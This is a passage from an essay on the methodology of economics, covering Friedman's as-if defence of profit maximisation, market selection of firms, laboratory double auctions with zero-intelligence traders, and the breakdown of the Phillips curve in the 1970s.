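The theory of the firm implies that managers who understand the question and answer truthfully will say they compare marginal cost with marginal revenue. Lester's survey results contradict this. Friedman set them aside because he held that a theory should be judged only on the phenomena it is designed to explain, in this case market prices and quantities. But Lester had also cited evidence that meets this standard, on how employment responded to changes in American minimum wages and to the Papen plan, a German job-creation scheme of 1932. Friedman acknowledged this in a note, and observed that only one of the economists who replied to Lester had discussed it.

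At a meeting of the American Economic Association in 1962, the economist Paul Samuelson called Friedman's position the "F-twist" and argued that it was a logical mistake. Every theory implies its own assumptions, so if all its consequences are true, its assumptions are true as well. If only some of its consequences are true, the evidence supports those and not the rest. He concluded that an economist should then keep the true part and drop the theory. This works as logic, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict a new case. The predictions that have succeeded so far don't cover the effects of next year's tax, and economists use a theory because it applies to cases that haven't been tested yet.

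At the same meeting Ernest Nagel, who objected to false assumptions but not to incomplete ones, identified a third kind of "unrealistic" assumption. It describes an ideal case, such as perfect competition, that no actual market matches exactly, and he accepted that theories need these assumptions too. Hoyningen-Huene argues that Friedman's claim about significant theories and unrealistic assumptions makes good sense if it is about ideal cases. He traces it to the sociologist Max Weber's *ideal types*, which are deliberately simplified pictures for comparison with real institutions. If the surveys are right, the assumption that managers calculate marginal cost is hard to defend as an ideal case.

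Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations, raised a different objection in a comment that Hausman reprints. Friedman had defended two doubtful statements, that businessmen want to maximise profit and that they can work out how, by appealing to the truth of a third, that market prices and quantities are the profit-maximising ones. Simon objected that nobody had ever observed the third to be true, since an economist is no better able than the firm to discover what the best price would have been. Any reason to believe it must therefore come from beliefs about how firms behave, and the evidence on that was against the theory.

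He proposed a *principle of continuity of approximation* instead. If real conditions are close enough to the ideal ones, conclusions drawn from the ideal will be approximately true. This is a good working rule, but it can fail badly. In 1971 the economist Peter Diamond described a market in which many shops sell the same article and visiting another shop costs a buyer a little, say 10 pence. If all the shops charge the competitive price, any of them can raise its price by 5 pence without losing a customer, because looking elsewhere costs more than that. Once they have all done so, each can do it again, until the price reaches the level a monopolist would set. If visits were free, the price would stay at cost. An error of only 10 pence in the assumed cost of a visit can therefore produce an error of any size in the predicted price.

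In *A Critique of Friedman's Critics* (1979), Lawrence Boland argued that the critics had failed because they judged Friedman by aims that an instrumentalist does not have. Friedman never inferred that the assumptions were true from the success of the predictions, so showing that this inference is invalid does not count against him. Bruce Caldwell replied in 1980 that one can reject instrumentalism without finding a logical error in it. Scientists want explanations as well as predictions, and someone who wants only predictions has no reason to prefer a theory to a bare correlation that predicts equally well. The two sides still disagreed about the aims of science, and neither had much to offer someone who cares only about predictions.

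Hausman argues that checking a theory's past predictions is not the only way to assess it, even if a good theory is one that correctly predicts a limited class of phenomena. Friedman's readers conclude from this definition that it is the only way. Hausman compares assessing a theory with buying a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but a test drive is not the only check worth making before we buy one, because it shows only a small sample of the car's performance. A mechanic who looks under the hood can tell us something about the rest, especially if we plan to use the car in new conditions or if it breaks down.

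The comparison allows for faults that do not matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska. It also allows that a friend's car that has run for seven years without trouble needs less inspection than a stranger's. But what an economist finds by inspection often does matter. Someone who had seen only the workshop's prices before demand rose would have thought the owner a near-perfect maximiser. Asking how the owner arrived at 66 would have revealed that the figure included rent and a fixed 10 per cent but took no account of demand, so it could be expected to stay the same when demand rose. The surveys that Friedman thought almost useless as tests provide this kind of information. He did accept that they might suggest why a prediction had gone wrong, which Hausman calls sensible but inconsistent. In 1968 Friedman himself rejected a well-known statistical relationship because of what it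 assumed about workers.

Some philosophers still defend instrumentalism. Julian Reiss (2012), in *Idealization and the Aims of Economics*, argues that economists' models are all false in ways that are hard to square with aiming at truth, that truth adds nothing once a model is useful, and that it is better to do what one can than to pursue knowledge of causes that economists seldom obtain. An instrumentalist can still examine a model's assumptions, just as a buyer looks under a car's hood to find out whether the car will be useful. How much one needs to know depends on the use. Hausman (1998), in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, points out that a barometer and a hammer are both instruments, but a barometer only helps us anticipate the weather, whereas a hammer lets us change something. A stable correlation is enough to anticipate events, but a government that wants to change them has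 to know their causes.

Friedman may not have held the view that Boland defended. Mäki finds in the essay an inconsistent mixture from which readers can take almost any position. Friedman attacked the theory of monopolistic competition, which covers markets between perfect competition and monopoly, because economists had adopted it for its realism. But if the realism of assumptions is irrelevant, it should not count against a theory. Mäki notes that Friedman did not compare the theory's predictions with those of the older theories. Mäki also argues that nobody can test an assumption directly. An economist who wants to know whether people maximise anything has to derive some observable behaviour and look for it. Both sides therefore test by predictions, and they differ over whether to look at the behaviour of managers or only at markets. Kevin Hoover (2009) reads the essay together with Friedman's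 research on money and concludes that Friedman was a realist about causes. Friedman's treatment of the leaves fits this, because he also explained why the predictions come true.

### Whether competition selects firms that maximise

Friedman argued that the prediction about firms is no accident. Whatever makes firms act as they do, whether habit, chance or calculation, those whose actions happen to come close to maximising profit will prosper and expand, and the others will lose money and shrink. If this is true, economists can predict what the surviving firms do without knowing how any manager thinks. Armen Alchian had published a similar idea three years earlier. Friedman noted the similarity, but wrote that his own example of the leaves had an independent origin.

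But Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, claimed less than Friedman did. A firm can survive with positive profits that fall short of the maximum. Just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs, a firm only has to beat its actual rivals. Alchian also doubted that "maximise profit" means anything as advice when the future is uncertain, because every action then has a range of possible outcomes, and the action with the highest average profit may also be the riskiest.

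Alchian illustrated selection with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that soon all the travellers still moving will be on that road, although none of them planned it. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, a different set of travellers will get through. The prediction is about which travellers keep going, so it holds even if none of them changes course, provided that some happened to choose the road that now has petrol.

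Luck can also produce very old firms. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. So a firm's long life is not a sign that it is well run unless we know how many firms started.

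Tjalling Koopmans replied in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise profit, then economists should assume selection itself. The theory would then be that firms with unsuitable policies are a minority and tend to fail. Economists would expect to find profit maximisation mainly in industries that are easy to enter and where survival is hard, and they would have to ask which industries those are. This seems to me a substantive improvement, because economists could work out where to expect the predictions to go wrong, which they cannot do from the as-if claim.

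Later economists worked out the conditions in detail. Sidney Winter, in work he began in the 1960s, pointed out that natural selection needs inheritance. A firm that makes the best decision one year by chance gains no lasting advantage unless it keeps making decisions the same way. Profitable firms must also use their profits to grow, or they will not displace the others. A rule that gives the best result at today's prices may give a poor one at tomorrow's, so even an industry already shaped by selection may respond badly to an unfamiliar change. The workshop's 10 per cent, for example, would survive as long as demand did not change.

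A firm's appetite for risk also matters. Suppose one firm puts all its capital each year into ventures that multiply it by 1.8 or by 0.5 with equal probability, an expected return of 15 per cent. Another firm earns a certain 8 per cent. The first firm maximises its expected return, but a good year and a bad year together leave it with only 90 per cent of what it had. After twenty years, the cautious firm has an 87 per cent chance of having more capital. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that investment markets tend to select for something close to the highest long-run rate of growth, so an investor who maximises expected return can disappear.

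In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) found a more direct conflict between profit and survival. Their firm has uncertain earnings and fails if it runs out of cash. Owners who would rather have money now than later keep only a limited reserve in the firm and take out anything above it, so a run of losses long enough to exhaust the reserve will eventually come. If the chance of such a run is 1 per cent a year, 37 per cent of these firms will last a century and fewer than 1 per cent will last five centuries. A firm that pays its owners less than they would like can build up its reserve and may survive for ever. After a long enough time, therefore, nearly all surviving firms will be ones that did not maximise profit for their owners.

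Blume and Easley returned to the question in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) and concluded that Koopmans had been right. They modelled a whole economy in which prices change as some firms grow and others shrink. When firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, selection favours those that maximise profit, as Friedman claimed, but the economy need not approach the efficient outcome that economists derive by assuming that all firms maximise profit. When firms can also raise money from investors, selection may not even favour the maximisers.

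An experiment in India shows that firms can miss profitable changes when competition is weak. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom et al., 2013) reports what happened when randomly chosen plants belonging to large textile firms near Mumbai received free advice from consultants on ordinary matters such as quality control and keeping track of stock. Compared with other plants, their productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more plants. The owners could have made these changes earlier, but most had not known about them or had not believed that they would be profitable. Competition had not forced them to find out, because tariffs kept out foreign rivals and well-run firms grew slowly, as their owners gave senior posts only to male relatives, of whom there were few.

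### Retail chains that charge the same price everywhere

Simon thought nobody could tell whether a firm was charging the profit-maximising price. With the data that shops now record at the till, economists can at least estimate it. If a 1 per cent rise in the price of an article always reduces sales by *e* per cent, where *e* is greater than 1, and the article costs the shop *c*, the price that maximises profit is

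p = c × e / (e − 1).

The profit-maximising price is one and a half times the cost when *e* is 3, and twice the cost when *e* is 2. A chain should therefore charge more where customers are less sensitive to price.

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, used weekly records of prices and sales from 73 American chains of food shops, drugstores and general stores to estimate how sensitive customers in each shop were to price. The estimates varied widely between shops in the same chain, as one would expect when some are in rich districts and others in poor ones, but prices hardly varied. They estimated that the median chain gave up about 16 million dollars of profit a year by not adjusting its prices to each shop's customers. Differences in average price between chains, however, were broadly what profit maximisation predicts.

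So the as-if claim predicts price differences between chains well, but price differences between shops of the same chain badly. Selection may be part of the reason. A chain succeeds or fails as a whole, and if its rivals also charge the same price everywhere, none of them gains an advantage over it, as in Alchian's example of a race in which everyone loafs.

People in the industry gave DellaVigna and Gentzkow other reasons, mainly that managers are slow to change their habits and that customers might resent paying more than people in the next town. A defender of the theory could reply that a chain that avoids resentment to protect its reputation may be maximising profit over a longer period than the estimate covers, but should then say what pricing would *not* count as maximising. Friedman put the same question to an economist who held that firms price at full cost except when the market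 makes them do otherwise, asking what evidence could contradict that claim.

The failure matters most when conditions change in one place. If a town's factory closes and residents have less to spend, they are likely to become more sensitive to price. An economist who assumes that each shop maximises its own profit will then predict that the local supermarket lowers its prices. But a chain with uniform prices will hardly lower them, because the town accounts for only a small part of its sales.

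## Laboratory markets that reach the predicted price

Economists who study real shops can only estimate how much customers value each product. In a laboratory, they can assign the values and costs themselves, so they know what price the theory predicts before anyone trades.

The theory of *competitive equilibrium* predicts that a market will settle at the price at which buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell. It assumes a very large number of traders who all know the going price and treat it as something they cannot change. The textbook account of how the market reaches this price goes back to Léon Walras in the 1870s and describes hardly any real market. An auctioneer calls out one price after another, the traders answer with the quantities they would buy or sell, and nobody trades until the quantities match.

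### Numbers on cards

In 1948 Edward Chamberlin described an experiment in which students walked about and bargained in pairs. Prices varied widely and the students missed much of the possible profit. Vernon Smith reported ten experiments with rules different from Chamberlin's in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). Each buyer had a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller had a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes any buyer could shout a bid and any seller an asking price, and anyone on the other side could accept. A pair that made a deal dropped out until the next period, when everybody started again with the same cards. Economists call this a *double auction*, because both sides name prices.

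Suppose that four buyers and four sellers hold these cards:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Seller's cost | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

At any price between 5 and 6, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell, so the equilibrium price lies in that range. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, because the price only divides the gain between them. The total gain from the three trades is (10 + 8 + 6) − (2 + 4 + 5) = 13, the most this market can produce.

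The cards don't force the traders to end up there. The buyers with 10, 8, 6 and 3 could buy from the sellers with 9, 5, 4 and 2 respectively. Everybody would then trade and nobody would lose, but the total gain would be only 7. *Allocative efficiency*, the traders' total gain as a share of the maximum, would be 54 per cent. Smith noticed that his cards allowed the same thing, and concluded that supply and demand by themselves set only broad limits on what happens.

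In Smith's first experiment, the students could have traded at any price from $0.75 to $3.25, and the predicted price was $2.00. The average price in the five periods was $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03. Prices in most of the other experiments also came close to the prediction, with a few dozen traders at most. When Smith handed out new cards that raised the predicted price from about $3.13 to $3.45, the average price rose to $3.68, above the prediction, and then fell to $3.52.

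When every seller had the same cost of $3.10, the price should have fallen to $3.10 but stayed about 20 cents higher. The profits were imaginary, so the sellers had little reason to sell at cost. Smith ran the experiment again with real money, including about five cents for completing a trade, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. In another experiment, only the sellers could name prices. The predicted price was $2.25, but by the third period the average had fallen to $2.12. It recovered when Smith let the buyers bid as well. These markets could reach the predicted price without the large number of traders that the theory assumes, but the result depended on who could name a price, which the theory leaves out.

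### One line of code

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a course on computerised trading that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. The students first traded by hand in a double auction with a predicted price of $82 to $86. Then they wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder for one to compete against. Sunder and a colleague, Dhananjay Gode, wrote a one-line strategy in which sellers ask a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and their value. The program had no memory and no objective to maximise, and its only restriction was that it never offered a trade at a loss. Twelve copies of it captured around 99 per cent of the possible gains, virtually the same as the students, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug.

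They published a fuller comparison in 1993, with five sets of supply and demand. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, puts the efficiency of both the graduate students and the random traders at close to 99 per cent. Random traders who were free to make losses reached about 90 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the cards. In the small market above, traders willing to make losses would carry on until all eight had traded, and the total gain would be 27 − 20 = 7, or 54 per cent of the maximum, whoever traded with whom. With other cards, the total gain could be negative.

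Random traders who refuse losses do well because large gains are much easier to stumble on than small ones. If the highest price allowed is 12, the chance that one random bid from a buyer with value *v* reaches one random ask from a seller with cost *c* is

(v − c)² / (2v(12 − c)).

The buyer with a value of 10 and the seller with a cost of 2 have a 32 per cent chance of trading. Only two possible trades in the small market are wasteful, one between the buyer with a value of 10 and the seller with a cost of 9, and the other between the buyer with a value of 3 and the seller with a cost of 2. Each has a one in 60 chance of happening.

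Gode and Sunder also solved a simple model to find out how bad things could get. In one version of it, a single seller has a cost of 0, the right buyer has a value of 1, and there is an unlimited crowd of other buyers with a lower value β. In each round all of them draw random prices, and if the highest bid reaches the lowest ask, those two trade. The crowd is so large that somebody in it always bids almost exactly β. The right buyer then gets the article in any one round with probability (1 − β²)/2, and somebody in the crowd gets it with probability β². If neither happens, everyone draws again. The efficiency to expect is therefore

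1 − 2β²(1 − β)/(1 + β²).

When β is 0.1, the crowd gets the article only 2 per cent of the time, though this wastes nine-tenths of the gain when it happens. When β is 0.9, the crowd usually gets the article, but only a tenth of the gain is wasted. The market does worst when β is about 0.6. The wrong buyer then wins more than half the time, and the market still captures 79 per cent of the gain on average. Sunder gives about 80 per cent as the minimum for the full model, which also has surplus sellers.

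### Who refuses the loss

Gode and Sunder concluded that the outcome depends mostly on the rules of the market, and that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary". They described the ban on losses as a discipline that the market imposes on its traders.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose a rule against trading at a loss. An auction house can stop buyers from spending money they do not have, but it cannot stop them from paying more than the article is worth to them, because it does not know what that is. To enforce the rule, it would have to question and search each buyer, then confiscate any cash above that value. The restriction therefore comes from the traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off, which economists call *individual rationality*. Gjerstad and Shachat add that Leonid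 Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had proved a more general result in 1975. If people propose trades at random but never one that would harm themselves, an economy without side effects on third parties will reach a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

I think Gjerstad and Shachat are right about where the restriction belongs, but the efficiency result is still surprising, because refusing to lose money is a much weaker requirement than maximising profit, and most people in a market meet it. Sunder now calls it a weak form of individual rationality. The 1975 theorem also gives a reason to expect high efficiency well beyond the five markets that Gode and Sunder simulated.

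The market's rules still matter, including some that nobody had thought important. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* describes a replication of the 1993 simulations in which the results depended crucially on one such rule. In Gode and Sunder's market, each trade cancelled all the standing bids and asks, and the traders then drew new prices. A buyer whose first bid was too low to be accepted therefore got another chance. If that bid had stayed in force, the buyer might never have traded.

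Random traders can also show what the rules do where equilibrium theory gives the wrong answer. The theory implies that a legal price ceiling above the equilibrium price has no effect, but in experiments with people such ceilings did have effects. Ladley reports that when Gode and Sunder simulated these experiments with random traders, five of the seven effects appeared, probably because a ceiling removes the highest asks even if trading at those prices would not have lasted. Once people had traded long enough for the price to settle, such a ceiling no longer moved it.

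Doyne Farmer and colleagues applied the idea to the London Stock Exchange in 2005. They used its records to estimate how often traders placed and cancelled orders, and assumed that order prices were random. According to Ladley, the model explained 96 per cent of the variance in the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and 76 per cent of the variance in how quickly prices drifted.

### Why the average price came out right

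Gode and Sunder also reported that the random traders' prices converged to the equilibrium. This is partly true within a single period. If the buyers with 10 and 8 have traded with the sellers with 2 and 4, only the buyer with 6 and the seller with 5 can still trade in the small market, so the last price has to be between 5 and 6. But in the next period all eight traders are back and prices scatter again. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. They ask us to imagine a wheat exchange where a contract sells for $624 just after the opening, $371 ten minutes later and then $736, with much the same happening every day, and few people would say that the price there had converged.

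The average price can be right even if single prices are not. It was right in Gode and Sunder's 1993 simulations, but Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, called this an artefact of the experiments. They calculated from the probabilities how far the average would miss the equilibrium price if supply and demand were not symmetric, and their simulations confirmed the result. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, explains that the average matches the equilibrium price only if the prices at which random traders can deal are spread evenly on both sides of it. Gode and Sunder's supply and demand curves were roughly symmetric, so they met this condition.

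The small market shows what happens when the condition fails. When one random bid meets one random ask and the trade takes place at whichever came first, the average price is halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The three buyers and three sellers who ought to trade will therefore have an average price of (24 + 11)/6, or 5.83, however they pair up, which is inside the predicted range of 5 to 6. If all four sellers instead have a cost of 5, the predicted price is 5, because at any higher price four sellers compete for three buyers. The halfway prices are then 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5, which average 6.5. Competition among the bids and asks would change that average but could not bring it down to 5, since no seller asks less than 5 and nearly every random ask is higher.

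This change does not reduce efficiency. The sellers are all alike, and the buyer whose value is 3 cannot afford to buy from any of them, so if trading goes on long enough, the other three will buy and the traders will capture the whole possible gain of 9. Random traders who refuse losses find the large gains whichever way the curves slope, so there is a lasting reason why the model predicts efficiency accurately. But their average price was accurate partly because of how Gode and Sunder drew the curves, and anyone who relied on it after a change in costs would have been misled.

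Cliff and Bruten concluded that a trader needs slightly more than zero intelligence to reach the equilibrium price. Their own program starts with a random profit margin and adjusts it according to what others bid, ask and accept. Suppose a seller with a cost of 5 and a margin of 20 per cent asks 6. If somebody else sells at 7, the program moves its price part of the way towards 7, say to 6.30, which is a margin of 26 per cent. If buyers are accepting lower offers from its rivals, it cuts the margin. Markets of such traders came significantly closer to the behaviour of people than markets of random traders did. Ladley points out that when random traders succeed, we know that strategy was unnecessary, but when traders with even this little skill succeed, we cannot tell how much the market's rules contributed. Researchers therefore still use the random trader for comparison. Cliff (2021), in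 *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, generalises it by adding a parameter that makes some prices more likely than others.

People's prices seem to have a more durable cause than the random traders' average. In one of Smith's experiments, no seller had a cost above $4.00, but the buyers' values were so high that the predicted price was $10.75. The average price was $5.29 in the first period. Sellers who had sold cheaply then saw others get more, and the average rose to $7.17, $9.06 and $10.90 over the next three periods. Random traders would have had about the same average throughout, because they do not notice what others are paid.

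## The Phillips curve and the policy changes of the 1960s and 1970s

The *Phillips curve* is the relation between unemployment and the rate at which wages or prices rise. Wages and prices tend to rise fast when unemployment is low, and to rise slowly or fall when it is high. This relation, one of the best known in economics, broke down in the 1970s, partly because workers and employers learned from prices. Sellers in one of Vernon Smith's laboratory markets learned in a similar way, raising their prices once they saw what others were getting.

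### A century of British wages

The Phillips curve comes from *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change* (Phillips, 1958), which compared British unemployment with the yearly change in money wages from 1861 to 1957. Phillips reasoned that employers outbid one another when workers are scarce, but that workers resist wage cuts when jobs are scarce. Wages should therefore rise quickly at low unemployment and fall only slowly at high unemployment.

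He sorted the years 1861 to 1913 into six bands of unemployment and averaged each band, so that the effects of booms and slumps would roughly cancel. The curve he drew through the averages was

w = 9.638 × u^(−1.394) − 0.9,

where u is the percentage of workers unemployed and w is the percentage rise in wages over a year. Wages rise by 8.7 per cent at 1 per cent unemployment, by 2.8 per cent at 2 per cent, and hardly at all at 5 per cent.

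The formula did well on years that Phillips had not used to fit it, which economists call *out-of-sample prediction*. From 1925 to 1929, unemployment averaged 10.94 per cent and wages fell by 0.60 per cent a year, compared with the 0.56 per cent fall the formula gives. From 1953 to 1957 it was never wrong by more than 0.2 percentage points, once Phillips had allowed seven months for wages to respond. He chose that delay after looking at the later figures, which made the test somewhat easier. He also exempted years in which import prices rose very fast, such as 1951, when wages rose by 10.5 per cent and the formula gave 5.2. He thought such years were rare except as a result of war. He estimated that unemployment of a little under 2.5 per cent would keep prices stable, and he called his conclusions tentative.

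### The American menu

Samuelson and Solow (1960), two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then looked for a similar relation in the United States in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*. The points on their diagram were widely scattered. They set aside the 1930s, when wages rose despite mass unemployment, and noticed that the relation had moved upwards after the Second World War. They guessed that, in the years just ahead, stable prices would require unemployment of about 5.5 per cent, and 3 per cent unemployment would come with inflation of about 4.5 per cent. They drew a smooth curve through these combinations and described it as a "menu of choice between different degrees of unemployment and price stability".

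Samuelson and Solow's curve was rougher than it looked. According to Hoover's (2014) reconstruction in *The Genesis of Samuelson and Solow's Price-Inflation Phillips Curve*, they estimated by eye, without a regression, how fast wages rose at a few levels of unemployment, then subtracted 2.5 points for productivity growth. Even so, the curve held up for most of a decade. In 1968, American unemployment was 3.6 per cent and consumer prices rose by 4.2 per cent.

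According to the usual history, governments then chose from the menu and accepted inflation to create jobs, until Friedman and Edmund Phelps pointed out the flaw. The Oxford economist James Forder rejects nearly all of this. His key evidence, in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve* (2010), is what economists wrote about the American paper in the 1960s. Most who cited it took it either as bad news, because it implied that full employment and stable prices did not go together, or as evidence that the American curve was unstable. Samuelson and Solow had themselves warned that their menu covered only the next few years and that policy might shift it, partly by changing expectations. The first clear claims Forder found that they had persuaded the profession of a lasting trade-off date from 1977, after Friedman had begun to describe the 1960s in that way.

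In a later book, Forder extended the argument to governments. Goutsmedt, in *James Forder, Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth*, reports that the curve was not central to the policy decisions of the 1960s. The curve appeared more regularly in official reports after 1975, notably in criticism of the earlier policies.

The British economist Charles Goodhart finds this only partly convincing. In his review of Forder, Goodhart (2018) recalls that economists in the British civil service knew the analysis in the 1960s, but that nobody there argued for more inflation to reduce unemployment. Ministers had a view of how much unemployment was acceptable, and if forecast inflation was then too high, they turned to wage and price controls. Goodhart adds that earlier economists knew that expected inflation affects wage demands, but largely missed the argument that inflation would keep rising if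 unemployment stayed too low.

Forder seems to be right that hardly anyone picked a point on a Phillips curve. But a government that sets an unemployment target and expects modest, steady inflation to go with it still relies on the relation the curve describes.

### What people expect

In his December 1967 presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *The Role of Monetary Policy*, Friedman (1968) objected that workers and employers care about real wages, meaning what the money will buy. He thought Phillips had implicitly assumed that everyone would expect stable prices whatever happened. In Brazil, people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75 per cent a year, so wages had to rise that fast just to keep up. When the government brought inflation down to about 45 per cent, wages still rose faster than prices, and unemployment rose sharply.

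Friedman set out the mechanism in more detail in his Nobel lecture, *Inflation and Unemployment* (1976). He argued that employers notice the price of their own product before they notice prices in general. If spending rises unexpectedly, an employer can offer a higher money wage that is still lower relative to the price of the product. Workers notice the higher wage before they notice that shop prices have risen, and take it for a real gain. More people therefore work until both sides realise that all prices have risen. Unemployment then returns to what Friedman called its *natural rate*, which depends on matters such as how easily people find suitable jobs.

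An invented economy shows what this does to a fitted curve. Suppose that

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment),

with everything in per cent, and that people have long expected inflation of 1 per cent. An economist who fits a line to the past will find that inflation equals 3.5 − 0.5 × unemployment. The fit is perfect, and nothing in the data shows that 1 of the 3.5 is an expectation. The line promises 2 per cent inflation at 3 per cent unemployment, which looks cheap.

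The government brings unemployment down to 3 per cent and keeps it there. In the first year inflation is 1 + 1 = 2 per cent, as the line predicted. But if people then start to expect the previous year's rate, inflation is 3 per cent in the second year, 4 per cent in the third and 11 per cent by the tenth. Suppose the government abandons the policy after five years, when inflation has reached 6 per cent. Unemployment of 5 per cent would only hold inflation at 6 per cent. Getting back to 1 per cent would take five years of unemployment at 7 per cent, which cancels the entire gain in jobs.

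Phelps (1967), in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, had already argued that the curve shifts up by one point for each point of expected inflation. On this view, a government that wants more jobs now must accept permanently higher inflation. Phelps also suggested that earlier studies had found a fairly stable curve because they had probably averaged several curves. These lay close together because expected inflation had varied only a little.

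Phillips's formula succeeded for a good reason while Britain was on the gold standard. Scarce labour pushes wages up, and the gold standard, which tied the value of money to gold, prevented any lasting inflation that workers would have learned to expect. British prices were slightly lower in 1913 than in 1861. The formula's success was therefore not an accident, but a government that used the curve to reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation would remove one of the conditions that made the curve reliable.

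One part of Phillips's evidence fits Friedman's account less well. Retail prices rose by about 2 to 5 per cent a year from 1953 to 1956, yet wages still followed the curve fitted to data from before 1914. Either workers were very slow to expect inflation, or some other change offset the effect of their expectations. Friedman could accept the first explanation, as he cited an estimate that lenders and borrowers had needed several decades to adjust fully to a change in inflation.

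### Stagflation

Between 1961 and 1969 American unemployment fell from 6.7 to 3.5 per cent, while consumer price inflation rose from 1.0 to 5.5 per cent. The correlation between the two was −0.84 over those nine years and +0.15 over the next ten. Economists called the combination of high inflation and high unemployment *stagflation*.

The table compares two inflation forecasts with the official annual averages. Both forecasts use the actual unemployment rate for the year. The first comes from a straight line fitted to the figures for 1961 to 1969. The second takes the previous year's inflation as the expected rate and uses the equation from the invented economy, whose numbers were not fitted to American data.

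| Year | Unemployment | Inflation | Line fitted to 1961–69 | Last year's inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 1972 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 1974 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 | −2.1 | 9.3 |
| 1976 | 7.7 | 5.8 | −1.2 | 7.8 |
| 1979 | 5.8 | 11.3 | 1.1 | 7.2 |

From 1970 to 1979 the fitted line missed by an average of 6.5 percentage points a year, while the equation that included expectations missed by 2.0. The error was larger in Britain, where about 4 per cent of workers were unemployed in 1975. Phillips's formula predicts a wage rise of half a per cent at that rate, but wages rose by more than 25 per cent.

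Expectations explain only part of the error. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and rose steeply again in 1979, and even the equation that included expectations was off by about five percentage points in 1974 and four in 1979. Phillips had made an exception for years when import prices soared, which could account for part of the British error as well.

The decade was also awkward for Friedman. If unemployment returns to its natural rate whatever the rate of inflation, inflation and unemployment should be unrelated over several years. In his Nobel lecture he acknowledged that higher inflation had often come with higher unemployment, and he suspected economists would have to bring politics into the theory to explain it. He also thought the American natural rate had risen, because more women and teenagers were looking for work and unemployment benefits had become more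 generous. The natural rate may well have risen, but nobody can observe it directly, so a theorist who lets it move can explain away many failed predictions.

### Friedman against his own rule

Picchio argues that anyone who followed the rule in Friedman's 1953 essay, that only a theory's intended predictions count, would have had no reason to listen to Friedman in 1967. The Phillips curve was about unemployment and inflation, and it had a good record of predicting them. Workers' beliefs about future prices were outside what it was meant to predict, so under the rule they would not have counted against it.

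Picchio imagines a Keynesian who accepts the argument of Friedman's essay. Keynesians held, with John Maynard Keynes, that governments should manage total spending to prevent unemployment. This Keynesian concedes to Friedman that the Phillips curve unrealistically assumes that expectations never respond to inflation, but replies that the curve works for the purpose at hand. Friedman could have pointed to a passage in the essay which allows assumptions to serve as indirect evidence for a theory. Picchio's Keynesian would answer that the passage lets plausible assumptions support a theory but does not let implausible ones discredit it, since Friedman had himself defended a theory that assumes leaves seek sunlight.

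An obvious defence is that Friedman's theory was a better predictor, because it implied a different relationship between inflation and unemployment and events in the 1970s matched it. The economists Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis, whom Picchio quotes, call this "one of the greatest successes of out-of-sample forecasting by a macroeconomist". In 1976 Friedman also described the episode as a case in which experience contradicted a hypothesis and scientists replaced it.

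The American figures give this defence some support. A forecaster with no theory could have predicted each year that inflation would be the same as the year before. The average error would have been 2.1 percentage points in the 1970s, hardly worse than that of the equation with expectations. From 1962 to 1969 it would have been 0.6 points, about the same as for the line fitted to those same years. Someone who cared only about next year's inflation could have given up the Phillips curve by 1969 without considering what workers expected.

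But this forecaster could not have told a government what would happen if it held unemployment at 3 per cent for ten years. No American government had tried this, so past predictions could not show whether Friedman or the Phillips curve was right. In his Nobel lecture, Friedman described the early scepticism about the curve as resting "primarily on theoretical rather than empirical grounds". Picchio adds that Friedman expected the first effects of higher inflation to last two to five years, and asks whether he should have kept quiet until they had worn off. Friedman did have evidence about inflation and unemployment from Brazil. But an American can learn very little from a country where prices rise by 75 per cent a year, unless there is a reason to think that workers in both countries respond to inflation in the same way.

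The defence therefore correctly describes how most economists came to accept the theory, and Picchio is right about how Friedman knew enough to give advice beforehand. Friedman still accepted some unrealistic assumptions, and he defined the natural rate as the outcome of an idealised set of equations for the whole economy, with actual market imperfections added. He questioned the one assumption that the policy itself would make false, much as a buyer in Hausman's used-car comparison might check the brakes before driving in the mountains.

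### When the parameter changes with the policy

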